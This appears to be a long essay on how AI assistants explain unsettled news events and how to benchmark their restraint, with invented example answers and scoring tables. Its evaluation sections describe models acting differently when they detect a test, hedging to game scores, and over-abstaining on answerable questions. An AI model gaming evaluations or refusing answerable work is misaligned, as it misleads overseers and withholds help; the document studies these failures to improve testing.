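In a toolkit for AI assistants that accompanies their 2025 study, the EBU and BBC call for accuracy, context, clear sources and a separation of fact from opinion. An answer about an unexplained event should also show readers the basis for saying "nobody knows yet", because that is a factual claim too.

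### The parts of a good answer

Seven kinds of information follow from these rules and from the ways in which early explanations go wrong.

| What to include | Why | When to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed facts, and who confirmed them | Readers can judge what the source was able to see and what it has to gain | Never |
| Unconfirmed reports, and where they began | Readers will probably meet them elsewhere and may mistake copies for confirmation | When few people have heard them, or when repeating them could harm someone |
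| What nobody knows yet | Readers can tell that the gap is in the evidence and not just in the answer | When the evidence settles the question |
| Whether the event is outside normal variation | Readers otherwise assume that there is something to explain | When it obviously is, as with a regional blackout |
| Causes that investigators are considering, with the evidence | Readers can follow later news and see why one theory gains ground | When the only candidates are guesses |
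| The time of the latest source | Someone who reads the answer at six can see that it describes three o'clock | Never, while the story is changing |
| When more information is due | Readers have a reason to wait | When nobody is investigating, as with most small market falls |

The assistant should use the word "confirmed" carefully. A grid operator can use its instruments to confirm when the power failed. If the operator also says its planning was sound, the assistant should report that as the operator's position.

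The direct reply should come first, even if it is only that nobody has established the cause. Any doubt should appear next to the claim it concerns. The 2025 Spec also allows a qualifier at the end of an answer, but someone checking the news on a phone may not read that far. The answer doesn't need a heading for each part, and about a hundred words will usually be enough.

### How wording supplies a cause

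An answer can contain all the right facts and still suggest a cause through its grammar. Journalists use many phrases that do this, and a model trained on news will have learned them.

| Wording | What a reader may take from it |
|---|---|
| Shares fell on fears of a rate rise | A cause, and one that nobody can observe directly |
| Shares fell amid fears of a rate rise | The same cause, although "amid" claims only that the two coincided |
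| Shares fell after the inflation figures | That the figures did it, although everything else that morning also came before the fall |
| Shares fell despite strong profits | That profits should have lifted them, so something stronger must have pulled them down |
| Shares fell on profit-taking | An explanation, although it adds little except that some people sold |
| The power failed during record solar output | That solar power was to blame |
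| The gunman, who had lost his job, opened fire | A motive |

Most of these phrases work because readers expect a writer to mention only what is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice made this expectation central to his account of conversation. If the gunman's job had nothing to do with the attack, a reader will wonder why the sentence mentions it.

One way to check a sentence that links two events is to reverse the outcome. If shares had risen, the writer could just as easily have written "rose as investors shrugged off inflation figures", so the figures explain very little. Another way is to replace the linking word with clock times. "The figures came out at ten, and the index fell between two and four" contains the same facts as "fell after the figures", but shows the reader how weak the connection is.

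Precise timing can strengthen a causal claim. If a market index dropped within a minute of a central bank's announcement, an assistant should write that the announcement very probably caused the fall. Banning causal words altogether would make answers vaguer without making them more accurate.

Attributing an explanation to its source is useful but not enough. "Analysts blamed the inflation figures" may be true, but the reader still can't tell whether the analysts had evidence or had only noticed the timing, as anyone could.

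### The market question

The events and figures in the following answers are invented. First, a poor answer to "Why did the market fall 0.6% today?":

> Shares fell 0.6% today on renewed inflation fears. The slide came after figures showed prices rising faster than economists had expected, and investors now worry that the central bank will keep interest rates high for longer.

A better one:

> The index closed down 0.6% at 4:30 p.m. It falls by at least that much on about one trading day in four, so there may be no particular reason. Several outlets blame this morning's inflation figures, which were slightly above forecasts. The timing offers little support for that explanation, because the index barely moved when the figures came out at 10 a.m. and drifted down during the afternoon.

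The poor answer gives a cause with "on" in its first sentence and again with "after" in its second. The better answer begins with the confirmed fall and the time of the price, which also guards against explaining a midday dip that had vanished by the close. It then tells the reader how common such falls are, since a 0.6% fall would otherwise sound unusual.

Both answers mention the inflation figures, since the reader will see them in other reports. The better answer attributes the theory to the outlets that hold it and tests it against the day's prices. "Slightly above forecasts" also gives a sense of scale that "faster than economists had expected" doesn't.

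The better answer leaves out the claim about worried investors. Somebody bought every share that somebody else sold that day, so the trades don't reveal a single mood. The answer also leaves out any claim that nothing caused the fall, because there is no evidence for that either. It includes no promise of further news, because nobody is likely to investigate a fall of this size.

If most of the fall had come in the minute after ten o'clock, the figures would have been the probable cause, and the better answer would have been too cautious.

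### The blackout question

Someone asks at about ten past three why the power failed across the region an hour ago. A poor answer:

> Multiple reports indicate that a substation fire caused the outage. The heatwave has probably strained the ageing network, which experts have long warned is vulnerable. Officials are still investigating.

A better one:

> Power went out across three counties at 2:10 p.m., and nobody has established the cause yet. The grid operator has confirmed a fault on its network and said in its latest update, at 3:05, that power is returning in the north. A local newspaper reports a fire at a substation, and other outlets have repeated its story. The fire service has not said whether the fire began before or after the power failed. Posts blaming a cyberattack offer no evidence except the size of the outage. The operator plans another update at 4 p.m. It's safest to stay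 well away from fallen power lines, and keeping the fridge closed will help food stay cold.

"Multiple reports" makes one newspaper's story look like several independent ones, so the better answer traces the story to that newspaper. It also identifies the fact that would help most, which is when the fire started. The same fault that cuts the power can also set a substation on fire, so the fire may not have caused the outage.

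The heatwave in the poor answer comes from general knowledge about power grids. Hot weather strains networks, but nothing in the answer connects it to this failure. The experts' warnings may also be true, but they would have been just as true the day before, when there was no outage, so they don't show what caused this one.

The better answer mentions the cyberattack claim because many people will have seen it, and gives the reason to doubt it without ruling it out. It also replaces "The situation is still developing" with the times of the last and next updates.

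The advice has its own paragraph and no hedges, because it applies whatever the cause turns out to be. If people were in immediate danger, for example from toxic smoke, the advice should come first.

### The gunman question

Here is a poor answer to "Why did the gunman do it?" on the evening of an attack at a council's offices:

> The gunman was a disgruntled former employee who had become increasingly isolated since losing his job. He had posted extremist material online, which suggests that the terror attack was politically motivated.

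A better one:

> Police have not announced a motive. They said at 6 p.m. that one man killed three people at the council offices this morning and died at the scene, and that officers were searching his home. Two newspapers report that he worked for the council until last year, which the council has not confirmed. If true, that might help explain why he chose the building, but very few people who lose a job turn to violence. A statement attributed to him is circulating online, and police have not said whether it is genuine. They will hold a briefing at 10 a.m. tomorrow. Police may take much longer to establish the motive, and it may never become clear.

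The poor answer calls the man disgruntled, but the report was only about his employment. Someone may have evidence that he was disgruntled, but the answer doesn't give any. It also offers a personal grievance and a political cause without distinguishing between the two explanations. Calling the event a "terror attack" assumes a motive before one is known, because whether an attack counts as terrorism usually depends on its purpose.

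The better answer separates why the killer chose the building from why he turned to violence. It mentions the statement attributed to him without repeating its contents, because the statement may be forged, and if it is genuine, repeating it gives him the audience he wanted. If someone has read the statement and asks whether it is real, the assistant should still discuss it properly.

Neither answer gives a name. A name that police haven't confirmed adds nothing to the explanation and could expose an innocent person to threats. The better answer also warns that tomorrow's briefing may not explain the motive, so that readers don't assume police are hiding it if they still say nothing about it.

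### Possible causes or only confirmed facts?

The better answers above give some possible causes but don't say how likely each one is. One can reasonably argue that an assistant should also estimate those probabilities, or that it should report only what officials have confirmed.

People who want the answer to say more argue that an assistant usually has some relevant knowledge about what causes blackouts, and that withholding it leaves the reader worse informed. The 2025 Spec treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. A probability is also clearer than a phrase such as "most likely", because "about 60%" shows a roughly 40% chance of another cause. A strict rule requiring confirmation can also suppress good information, such as the early and correct report that a falling conductor had probably started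 the Czech blackout.

The opposing argument is that the numbers have no sound basis in the first hours. Suppose that after a blackout an assistant gives equipment failure a 50% chance, a storm 30% and a cyberattack 20%. These add up to 100%, so the assistant has assumed that the cause is on its list. If a quarter of such blackouts have some other cause, the figures should be 37.5%, 22.5% and 15%, with 25% left over. An hour after the Iberian blackout, an assistant should probably have given "something else" more than 50%, since few people would have listed the actual cause, a cascade of generators disconnecting because of high voltage.

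Naming a possible cause also carries a risk that the stated probability doesn't reflect. A reader may remember the cyberattack and forget the 20%, and a false belief can persist after a correction. When the suspect is a person or a country, the harm can be serious even if the probability is perfectly calibrated. Telling thousands of people that a named man has a 20% chance of being the gunman is likely to cause him serious distress, and at that probability four out of five men named this way would be innocent.

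The dispute depends largely on whether assistants' probabilities are reliable that early, and nobody has published a measurement of this. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI advises models not to express uncertainty as percentages unless someone asks. That seems like the right default when an assistant is explaining what caused an event.

Probabilities are most suitable for common failures whose causes engineers have counted, such as household power cuts, especially when the person asking can check. They are also worth giving when they would change what someone should do. For rare events, attacks and anything involving a suspect, the assistant should generally keep to confirmed facts. For small market moves, a list of candidate causes would mislead unless it included "no particular cause", usually first.

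By default, the assistant should give the confirmed facts, name any cause that someone with access to the evidence is investigating, and describe that evidence. If it adds a number, it should say which cases the number comes from.

### When the assistant cannot find the event

A search that finds nothing may mean that the event never happened, that it is too recent for anyone to have reported it, or that the search failed. How much the empty result counts against the user's claim depends on how likely the search was to find a report if the event had happened.

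Suppose that 90% of people who ask about a power cut have really had one. If theirs began ten minutes ago, a search might find a report of it only 20% of the time. After an empty search, the chance that it happened is

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 88%

So the assistant has hardly any reason to doubt them. If they ask about a regional blackout from yesterday, which a working search would find 99% of the time, the same calculation gives about 8%. If the assistant never ran a search, it has learned nothing, and the figure is still 90%.

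"That didn't happen" is therefore a poor reply to someone asking about the last few minutes. A better one would be:

> A search at 3:12 p.m. found no reports of a power cut in your area, but very recent cuts often take a while to appear. The grid operator's outage map may show one sooner. If your neighbours have power, the problem may be in your fuse box.

This answer tells the person what the assistant did and when, and covers both possibilities. It also doesn't invent a cause for the power cut, which may just be a blown fuse. For yesterday's supposed blackout, the assistant can be firmer and say that an event of that size would almost certainly have left reports. It should then ask where the person heard about it, because they may have the date or place slightly wrong.

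An assistant that can't search should say so. It can explain that the event may have happened after its training data ended, and suggest where to look.

### When an earlier answer was wrong

Suppose the assistant had given the poor answer about the substation fire, and the person comes back that evening. Silently switching to a new explanation would leave them with two causes and no way to choose between them. A good correction would be:

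> The earlier answer, that a substation fire caused the outage, was wrong. The grid operator said at 6:40 p.m. that the fire started after the power had failed. It has traced the outage to a faulty transformer and does not yet know why the transformer failed.

The correction mentions the old cause, the fire, because this reader has already heard it. It also explains why that cause was dropped and gives the new one. If no new cause had been known, the assistant could still have explained that the fire started too late to be the cause. The assistant should not apologise at such length that the new facts get lost.

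If the assistant said that nobody had found the cause and the operator later finds it, the earlier answer is out of date, and the assistant need only say "the operator has now found the cause." If the assistant gave a possibility a 20% chance and it proved false, that wasn't necessarily a mistake either. Calling every such change an error would teach readers that careful answers are unreliable.

A user who insists that the earlier answer was wrong may be mistaken. The assistant should check the latest reports before withdrawing it, since some models abandon correct answers when a user merely expresses doubt. The earlier answer may also have come from a different model. Anthropic tells Claude in a published prompt that people can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that give a different knowledge cutoff may be accurate.

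An assistant that remembers past conversations could also correct a wrong explanation it gave for an event when the person returns with an unrelated question. The October 2026 Model Spec has a new section on memories and earlier conversations, but Newsroom America describes its purpose as understanding people's intentions and preferences. Using the same memory for corrections would take little new technology, although some people would find it intrusive to hear about last week's blackout when they had asked for a recipe. A correction would be easier to justify if the earlier explanation had falsely accused someone.

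## How can restraint be measured?

Developers need a way to check whether their assistant follows the rules for a good answer. The usual measure of a model is accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. But on questions about why something happened, an assistant that always names a cause can score higher than one that does so only when the evidence supports it.

### A hundred questions

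A hypothetical test has 100 questions about why events in the news happened. Forty are about events with no particular cause, such as small market falls. Thirty are about events whose cause investigators haven't found yet but will, and thirty are about events whose cause is already well established. Three assistants take the test. The guesser always names a cause, the silent assistant never does, and the selective assistant names one only when it considers the evidence good enough.

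| | Guesser | Silent assistant | Selective assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular cause (40) | 40 wrong | 40 abstentions | 3 wrong, 37 abstentions |
| Cause not yet known (30) | 9 right, 21 wrong | 30 abstentions | 5 right, 2 wrong, 23 abstentions |
| Known cause (30) | 27 right, 3 wrong | 30 abstentions | 26 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions |
| All questions (100) | 36 right, 64 wrong | 100 abstentions | 31 right, 7 wrong, 62 abstentions |

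An explanation counts as right if it matches what investigators eventually establish. The guesser has the highest accuracy on this measure, at 36%, compared with 31% for the selective assistant and 0% for the silent one, but nearly two-thirds of the guesser's explanations are false.

One remedy is to count abstaining as the correct answer whenever nobody knows the cause or there isn't one. The selective assistant then scores 86% and the guesser 27%. But the silent assistant scores 70% without explaining anything, and would score 90% if only ten of the hundred events had a known cause.

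A test should therefore report separately how often an assistant names the known causes and how often it holds back on the other questions. The guesser gets 90% and 0%, the silent assistant 0% and 100%, and the selective assistant 87% and 86%.

### What a wrong cause should cost

Developers often want a single score as well, so that they can choose between models. Suppose a right cause earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points, and abstaining earns 0. If an assistant's best explanation has a probability *p* of being right, naming it earns on average

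*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). If the penalty for naming a wrong cause equals the reward for naming a right one, the assistant should name a cause only when it is more likely right than wrong. The table shows how the three assistants do as the penalty rises.

| Cost of a wrong cause (*c*) | Name a cause only above | Guesser | Silent assistant | Selective assistant |
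|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36 | 0 | 31 |
| 1 | 50% | −28 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 75% | −156 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | −540 | 0 | −32 |

With no penalty for naming a wrong cause, the score is the number of right answers, and the guesser scores highest. It loses its lead once the penalty exceeds about 0.09 points. The selective assistant scores higher than silence until the penalty passes about 4.4 points, because 82% of the causes it names are right. If the penalty is 9 points, as it perhaps should be for a killer's motive, the selective assistant scores lower than silence.

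Kalai and colleagues use the same rule in reverse, starting from a confidence threshold *t* and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (For 75% their paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) If a question doesn't state the threshold, a bold model will score higher when the hidden penalty is low and a cautious one will score higher when it is high, so the scores don't show which model better estimates whether its answers are correct.

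However, people who ask about the news don't state a penalty. A test should include some questions that mention a penalty and some that don't. If an assistant holds back only when the instructions mention one, it can hold back but doesn't do so in ordinary conversation.

### Scoring a stated probability

The scoring rule gives the same score to an assistant that is 51% sure of a cause and one that is 99% sure, if both name it. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes the stated probability into account. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. An assistant that says there is an 80% chance that a substation fire caused a blackout scores 0.04 if the fire did cause it and 0.64 if it didn't. Always saying 50% gives a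 score of 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the real chance is *q* and the assistant states *p*, its average score will be

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The assistant's average Brier score, where lower is better, is lowest when the probability it states matches the real chance of the event. If the real chance is 60%, saying 60% scores 0.24 on average, while saying 100% scores 0.40. The remaining 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which the assistant can't change.

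When there are several possible causes, the score is the sum of the squared differences for all of them, which penalises an assistant for leaving out "something else". Suppose an assistant gives equipment failure 50%, a storm 30% and a cyberattack 20%. If the cause turns out to be none of them, it scores 1.38. If it had kept back 25% for other causes and shrunk the rest in proportion, it would have received a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.78.

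A Brier score compares stated probabilities with a known outcome, so it suits explanations of blackouts better than explanations of small market falls, because nobody is likely to publish a finding on what caused a small fall.

Another method tests whether an assistant is less confident in the explanations that are more likely to be wrong. The assistant gives its best explanation and its confidence for every question. Testers sort the answers from most to least confident, then calculate the error rate among the top ten, the top twenty, and so on. They plot this rate against coverage, the share of questions the assistant would answer if it stopped at that point.

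In the invented test, the selective assistant covers 38% of the questions with an error rate of 18%, and the guesser covers all of them with an error rate of 64%. If the guesser's 38 most confident answers contained only 7 errors, it would be as good at judging evidence as the selective assistant, and its developer would only need to set a higher confidence threshold. If its error rate were about 64% at every level of coverage, raising the threshold would not reduce that rate.

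Assistants that search the web may be poor at judging how likely they are to be right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied models working through tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps they had taken.

### Tests of abstention

The largest test of abstention is Meta's *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. It measures recall, the share of those questions on which a model abstains, and precision, the share of its abstentions that are appropriate. The 20 models tested did best on questions to which nobody knows the answer, with nearly perfect results on one such set. They did much worse when a question left out necessary information or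 rested on a false premise.

Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. Doubt often appeared in their written reasoning but not in their final answers.

The good results on questions with unknown answers are encouraging for questions about blackouts, but the test's questions are usually easier to recognise as unanswerable. Many of them will stay unanswerable for years, while the cause of a blackout can be unknown at noon and known at two. The test also counts abstaining as correct on questions about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, but an assistant with web search should look those events up instead.

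All of these models are now old, but recent tests suggest that abstention remains a problem. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. An assistant that judges evidence well should abstain much more often after the change. The paper reports that abstention rose by only about 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra.

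The models differed far more in how often they abstained when a correct answer was available. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol did so 0.2% of the time, the Gemini models about 6%, the Claude models 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Some of those abstentions may have been justified, since a model should abstain when it doesn't know the answer. But a developer who looked only at the questions with no correct answer would have mistaken a general tendency to abstain for good judgement.

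Pairing questions in this way is the best protection against that mistake. *AgentAbstain* (2026) gives AI agents pairs of tasks, one they should carry out and one they should decline, and counts a pair only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts or never acts therefore scores zero.

| Model | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 65% | 59% |
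| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 79% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tie for first place, but one errs towards acting and the other towards declining. The design would suit news well, although the tasks are not about it. A tester could ask the same question twice, such as why the power failed, once with the repair crew's report among the sources and once without it.

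*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models on documents returned by a search, which is closer to how assistants answer from live news. GPT-4.1 mini attempted nearly all the answerable questions but correctly declined only 33% of the unanswerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 88% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 79% of the answerable ones. Letting models search repeatedly made them worse at declining and hardly changed how often they attempted answerable questions. An assistant that keeps searching for the cause of a blackout may likewise find enough material to convince itself that it has found one.

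### Tests of knowledge

The best-known score that penalises wrong answers is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Based on its other published figures, Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 3 points instead of 1, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. The ranking depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is a reason to publish results for several penalties.

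Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. On its own, this figure has the same flaw as counting abstentions, because the silent assistant in the invented test would get a perfect 0%.

These scores are weak evidence of how a model handles why-questions, because every question on the test has a settled answer that the model either remembers or doesn't. Caution also seems to vary between tests. Fable 5.1 was among the Claude models that abstained on more than a third of the Arctic questions, but on this test it left at most about 10% without a full answer. The formats differ, so neither figure reliably indicates how often it would hold back when asked to explain a market fall.

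### Tests with changing facts

Tests of web search cover recent events but mostly avoid unsettled ones. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) draws its questions from recent news so that models can't have learned the answers in training. It deliberately includes only questions whose answers don't change as events unfold, although a version with changing answers is in development.

*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions whose answers change, such as who holds a record. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 70.1% correctly with search and 48.6% without it. On the hardest questions, the best model answered only 56.2% correctly.

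To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers also checked whether the search had found the necessary information, then gave the model only the correct pages, and finally added the other pages back. The leading models often answered correctly when they had only the correct pages but failed when conflicting pages were included. Suzgun and colleagues had traced most errors to the search itself, but each of their questions came from a single recent article, so the models had less conflicting information to resolve.

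Hu and colleagues point out that in earlier tests the wrong pages were nearly always older than the right ones, so a model could succeed by trusting the newest page. During breaking news, the newest page may be a copy of a rumour that officials have already denied, so a test of restraint needs to include such pages.

It also needs someone to keep the reference answers up to date. When the researchers checked those answers for mistakes, 86% of the mistakes they found were due to facts or supporting pages that had since changed.

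### The test closest to a why-question

SemEval is a yearly set of competitions for language-processing systems. In one of its 2026 tasks, systems had to identify the direct cause of a news event. *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,831 questions about events reported between 2016 and 2025. Each question came with four possible causes and about 20 news articles, some irrelevant. More than one cause could be correct, and for some questions, one option was that none of the others was correct.

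In the published example, the event to be explained is that videos of the assassination of Shinzo Abe, Japan's former prime minister, have circulated online. The correct cause is that a man fired twice at Abe. The wrong options include the fact that the gun was handmade.

A system scored 1 for choosing exactly the correct causes, 0.5 for choosing only some of them, and 0 if it included a wrong one. Many teams responded by making their systems more conservative, for example by checking each option separately. This is some evidence that penalising wrong causes leads developers to build more careful systems. The best system scored 0.95.

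Even that score doesn't show that the system would hold back during breaking news:

- A wrong cause and no answer both scored 0, so guessing was still free.
- "None of the others" means that the cause is not on the list, which is different from nobody knowing it.
- Only direct causes counted. For a blackout, an answer that mentioned both a fallen line and the lack of spare capacity might have lost marks for including the more useful explanation.
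- The articles could include reports from long after the event, when the cause was already clear.

People also struggled to agree on the causes. Three annotators judged whether one event had directly caused another, and their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers discarded the pairs on which all three disagreed, which may be the pairs most like breaking news.

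### What forecasting shows

In live forecasting tests, participants give probabilities before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight can't help. In ForecastBench, AI systems and people predict things like economic figures and election results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The comparison relies on human forecasts last collected in 2024.

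Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a separate contest with current human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

AI systems can therefore give useful probabilities about uncertain events, so it is harder to argue that an assistant should never give one. But the leading systems are mostly specialised, and predicting an event is different from explaining it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, among the abilities that researchers still need to test. These forecasts are closer to causal questions, although an election result and a crash can also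 be correlated because something else causes both.

Testers could turn some why-questions into forecasts. On the day of a blackout, they could ask the assistant for the probability that the final official report will name a fallen line as the trigger, then calculate the Brier score when the report comes out. This would supply the missing evidence on whether early probabilities for causes are accurate. It would take up to a year for each blackout, and it wouldn't work for a 0.6% market fall.

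### A test with saved news

No existing benchmark combines an unsettled event, a why-question and the sources that people had at the time. A test that did could work as follows:

1. Save news pages continuously, because nobody knows in advance which events will matter. Keep the versions available one hour, one day and one month after each event.
2. Let the assistant search only the saved pages, tell it the date and time they represent, and ask why the event happened.
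3. Repeat the question with the later pages, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers have no influence.
4. Mix in placebos, which are cases where there is no cause to find or where the sources have nothing to do with the event.
5. Mix in events with a cause that was clear at once.
6. Grade every causal claim against the sources available at that moment, and again against what investigators later established.

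The right answer depends on what the saved pages contain. Nobody knew the cause of the Iberian blackout a day later. In the Czech blackout, the grid operator had already named a fallen conductor as the cause by then. An assistant that said "the cause is not yet known" a day after each blackout would have been right about the Iberian one and too cautious about the Czech one.

Saving the pages is essential because date-filtered searches can't reliably exclude later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and searched for pages from before each question opened. Despite Google's date filter, 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major later information, and 41% returned a page that revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

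The information leaked in four ways. Publishers had updated old pages or added links to newer stories beside them. Some pages had the wrong date. Others revealed the answer by what they left out, such as a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 that mentioned no war.

The leaks made a model look much better than it was. On 93 questions, its average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.24 with clean pages, about what it would have got by always saying 50%, and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. The same leaks in a test of why-questions would make an assistant look much better at finding causes than it is.

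Even when all the pages a search returns are genuinely old, their order can reveal what happened later. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022. The top results were about conflict in the Middle East, although the date only became associated with it in 2023. A search for the cause of an old blackout could similarly put the right theory first because later readers were interested in it. Testers therefore need their own search engine that ranks the saved pages without using any later information.

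### Placebos and clear causes

An ordinary day on which the market fell 0.6% is the most realistic placebo, but nobody can prove that the fall had no particular cause. *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?* (2026), which tests models on causal structure in financial news, warns that several mechanisms may fit the same market move and that its own causal graphs are not validated. A series of random numbers presented as an index certainly has no cause in the news, but it is artificial. A test should include both kinds of placebo and report their results separately.

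Testers can also give the assistant unrelated news in place of the real news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested AI agents that traded shares this way. In some runs, the agents saw another company's headlines for each company, with the names changed to match. In the ordinary runs, the agents gave news as their reason for 29% of decisions, yet they decided no better with the real headlines than with the swapped ones or with no news at all. If an assistant explains a market fall just as confidently from another company's news, its explanation doesn't depend much on the evidence.

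Another placebo test is to reverse the outcome. A tester could tell an assistant that an index rose on a day when it fell, and see whether it still cites the same inflation figures as the cause. News can sometimes push prices either way, so one such answer proves little, but an assistant that does this every time is fitting its explanations to the outcome. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to match news with price changes in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The model repeatedly chose the same article about the cryptocurrency Ethereum as the cause of moves in different directions, even though the article had reported that Ethereum was trading flat.

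Including events with clear causes keeps a test from rewarding an assistant that never offers an explanation. These might be a market that jumped in the same minute as a central bank's announcement, or a blackout for which a repair crew had already found the broken line. They should resemble the placebos as closely as possible. If the events with clear causes are all dramatic and the placebos are all dull, the assistant can pass by explaining only the dramatic ones.

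Testing more cases also makes the score more precise. If an assistant names 26 of 30 known causes, its score of 87% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With the same score on 300 cases, the margin falls to about 4 points.

### Grading each claim twice

A long answer may contain several causal claims, and a good one can lead graders to miss a bad one. Graders should therefore list the claims and judge each one against the evidence available at the time and against what came out later.

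| What investigators later established | The sources supported the claim | The sources did not support it |
|---|---|---|
| It was right | A good explanation | A lucky guess |
| It was wrong | A reasonable mistake | An invented cause |
| Nobody ever settled it | A reasonable inference | An unsupported claim |

The guesser's nine right answers about causes not yet known belong under "a lucky guess". If they counted as errors, its score with *c* = 1 would fall from −28 to −46. Even a well-calibrated assistant will make reasonable mistakes, but if it makes them often, it is trusting weak sources too much. The bottom row is important for motives because officials may never announce one.

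Graders who judge whether the sources supported a claim should not know how the investigation ended. Fischhoff found that people who know an outcome think it was more likely all along. A grader who knew that voltage control had failed in Spain might think an early guess about voltage was obvious from the evidence. Other graders can check the claims against the final report.

Graders also need rules for wording that only suggests a cause. *Stock Pattern Assistant (SPA)* (2025), which presents a tool for describing share prices, instructed its language model to write that events "coincided with" price moves, never that they "caused" them. A grader who looks only for causal verbs would find nothing wrong with such an answer, even if it mentioned a single event and readers took that as the reason. The best check is to show the answer to some readers and ask them what the cause was.

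An assistant's reason for abstaining should count as well. "Nobody knows yet" is false if the operator has published its findings and the search missed them. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked six older models whether missing documents, an unclear question or their own limited ability kept them from answering. The best model was right only 55% of the time, and most tended to say the question was unclear.

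### How a good score can mislead

Even with saved pages, a model may already know from training what caused an event. A model released in late 2026, for example, may have learned the cause of the Iberian blackout, and would then look perceptive if it doubted the weather story. Removing names doesn't reliably help, since models in the market study by Dehkordi and colleagues could often still identify the company. Testers can ask each question once without sources and discard any event whose cause the model already knows. Using events from after the knowledge cutoff is safer, but official findings may take months to appear, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

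Graders can also prefer a good story to an answer that admits something is unknown. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people who rate answers often favour confident, fluent ones over hedged ones, and that automated systems trained on their ratings inherit this preference. This bias is more likely when graders give an overall rating than when they check whether a particular source supports a particular sentence.

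Most large tests use another language model as the grader, and its mistakes can make careful and careless assistants look more alike than they are. In Kirichenko and colleagues' test, the grader identified abstentions correctly 88% of the time. If it were as likely to mistake an abstention for an answer as the reverse, an assistant that abstained on 10% of questions would appear to abstain on about 20%, and one that abstained on 90% would appear to abstain on about 80%.

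The grader's instructions could also sway its decision when an answer is ambiguous. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reproduces that test's grading prompt, which shows the grader whether abstaining was the right response before it decides whether the model abstained.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. An index that no website mentions, or a set of news pages that all stop at the same minute, would be a strong clue. Even helpful instructions can produce restraint that is absent in ordinary use. For example, models called random numbers random far more often when the instructions allowed for that answer. Developers can check by comparing test results with real conversations. If an assistant names causes for 20% of small market falls in the test but 80% in everyday use, the test is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour.

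Developers may also train their models on public questions, so testers should keep some questions private. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, which suggests that such training had not distorted its results.

Finally, an assistant can exploit the scoring by hedging. If it answers "It was probably the inflation figures, although other factors may have played a part," a lenient grader might count the answer as right if the figures were the cause and as an abstention if they weren't. This could happen in practice, because Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly enough to include answers with caveats. If the guesser in the invented test added such a caveat to every answer, it would keep its 36 right answers and lose nothing for the 64 wrong ones. With *c* = 1, it would score 36 points,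 compared with 24 for the selective assistant.

Graders should decide how to score a hedged claim before they know whether it is true. "Probably the inflation figures" names a cause, so it should earn the point if it is right and be penalized if it is wrong. For weaker phrases, testers can ask a sample of readers how likely the cause seems from the answer, and calculate a Brier score from their replies. An assistant that attaches "may have contributed" to every headline would then score badly, because readers would find the true and false causes equally and moderately likely.
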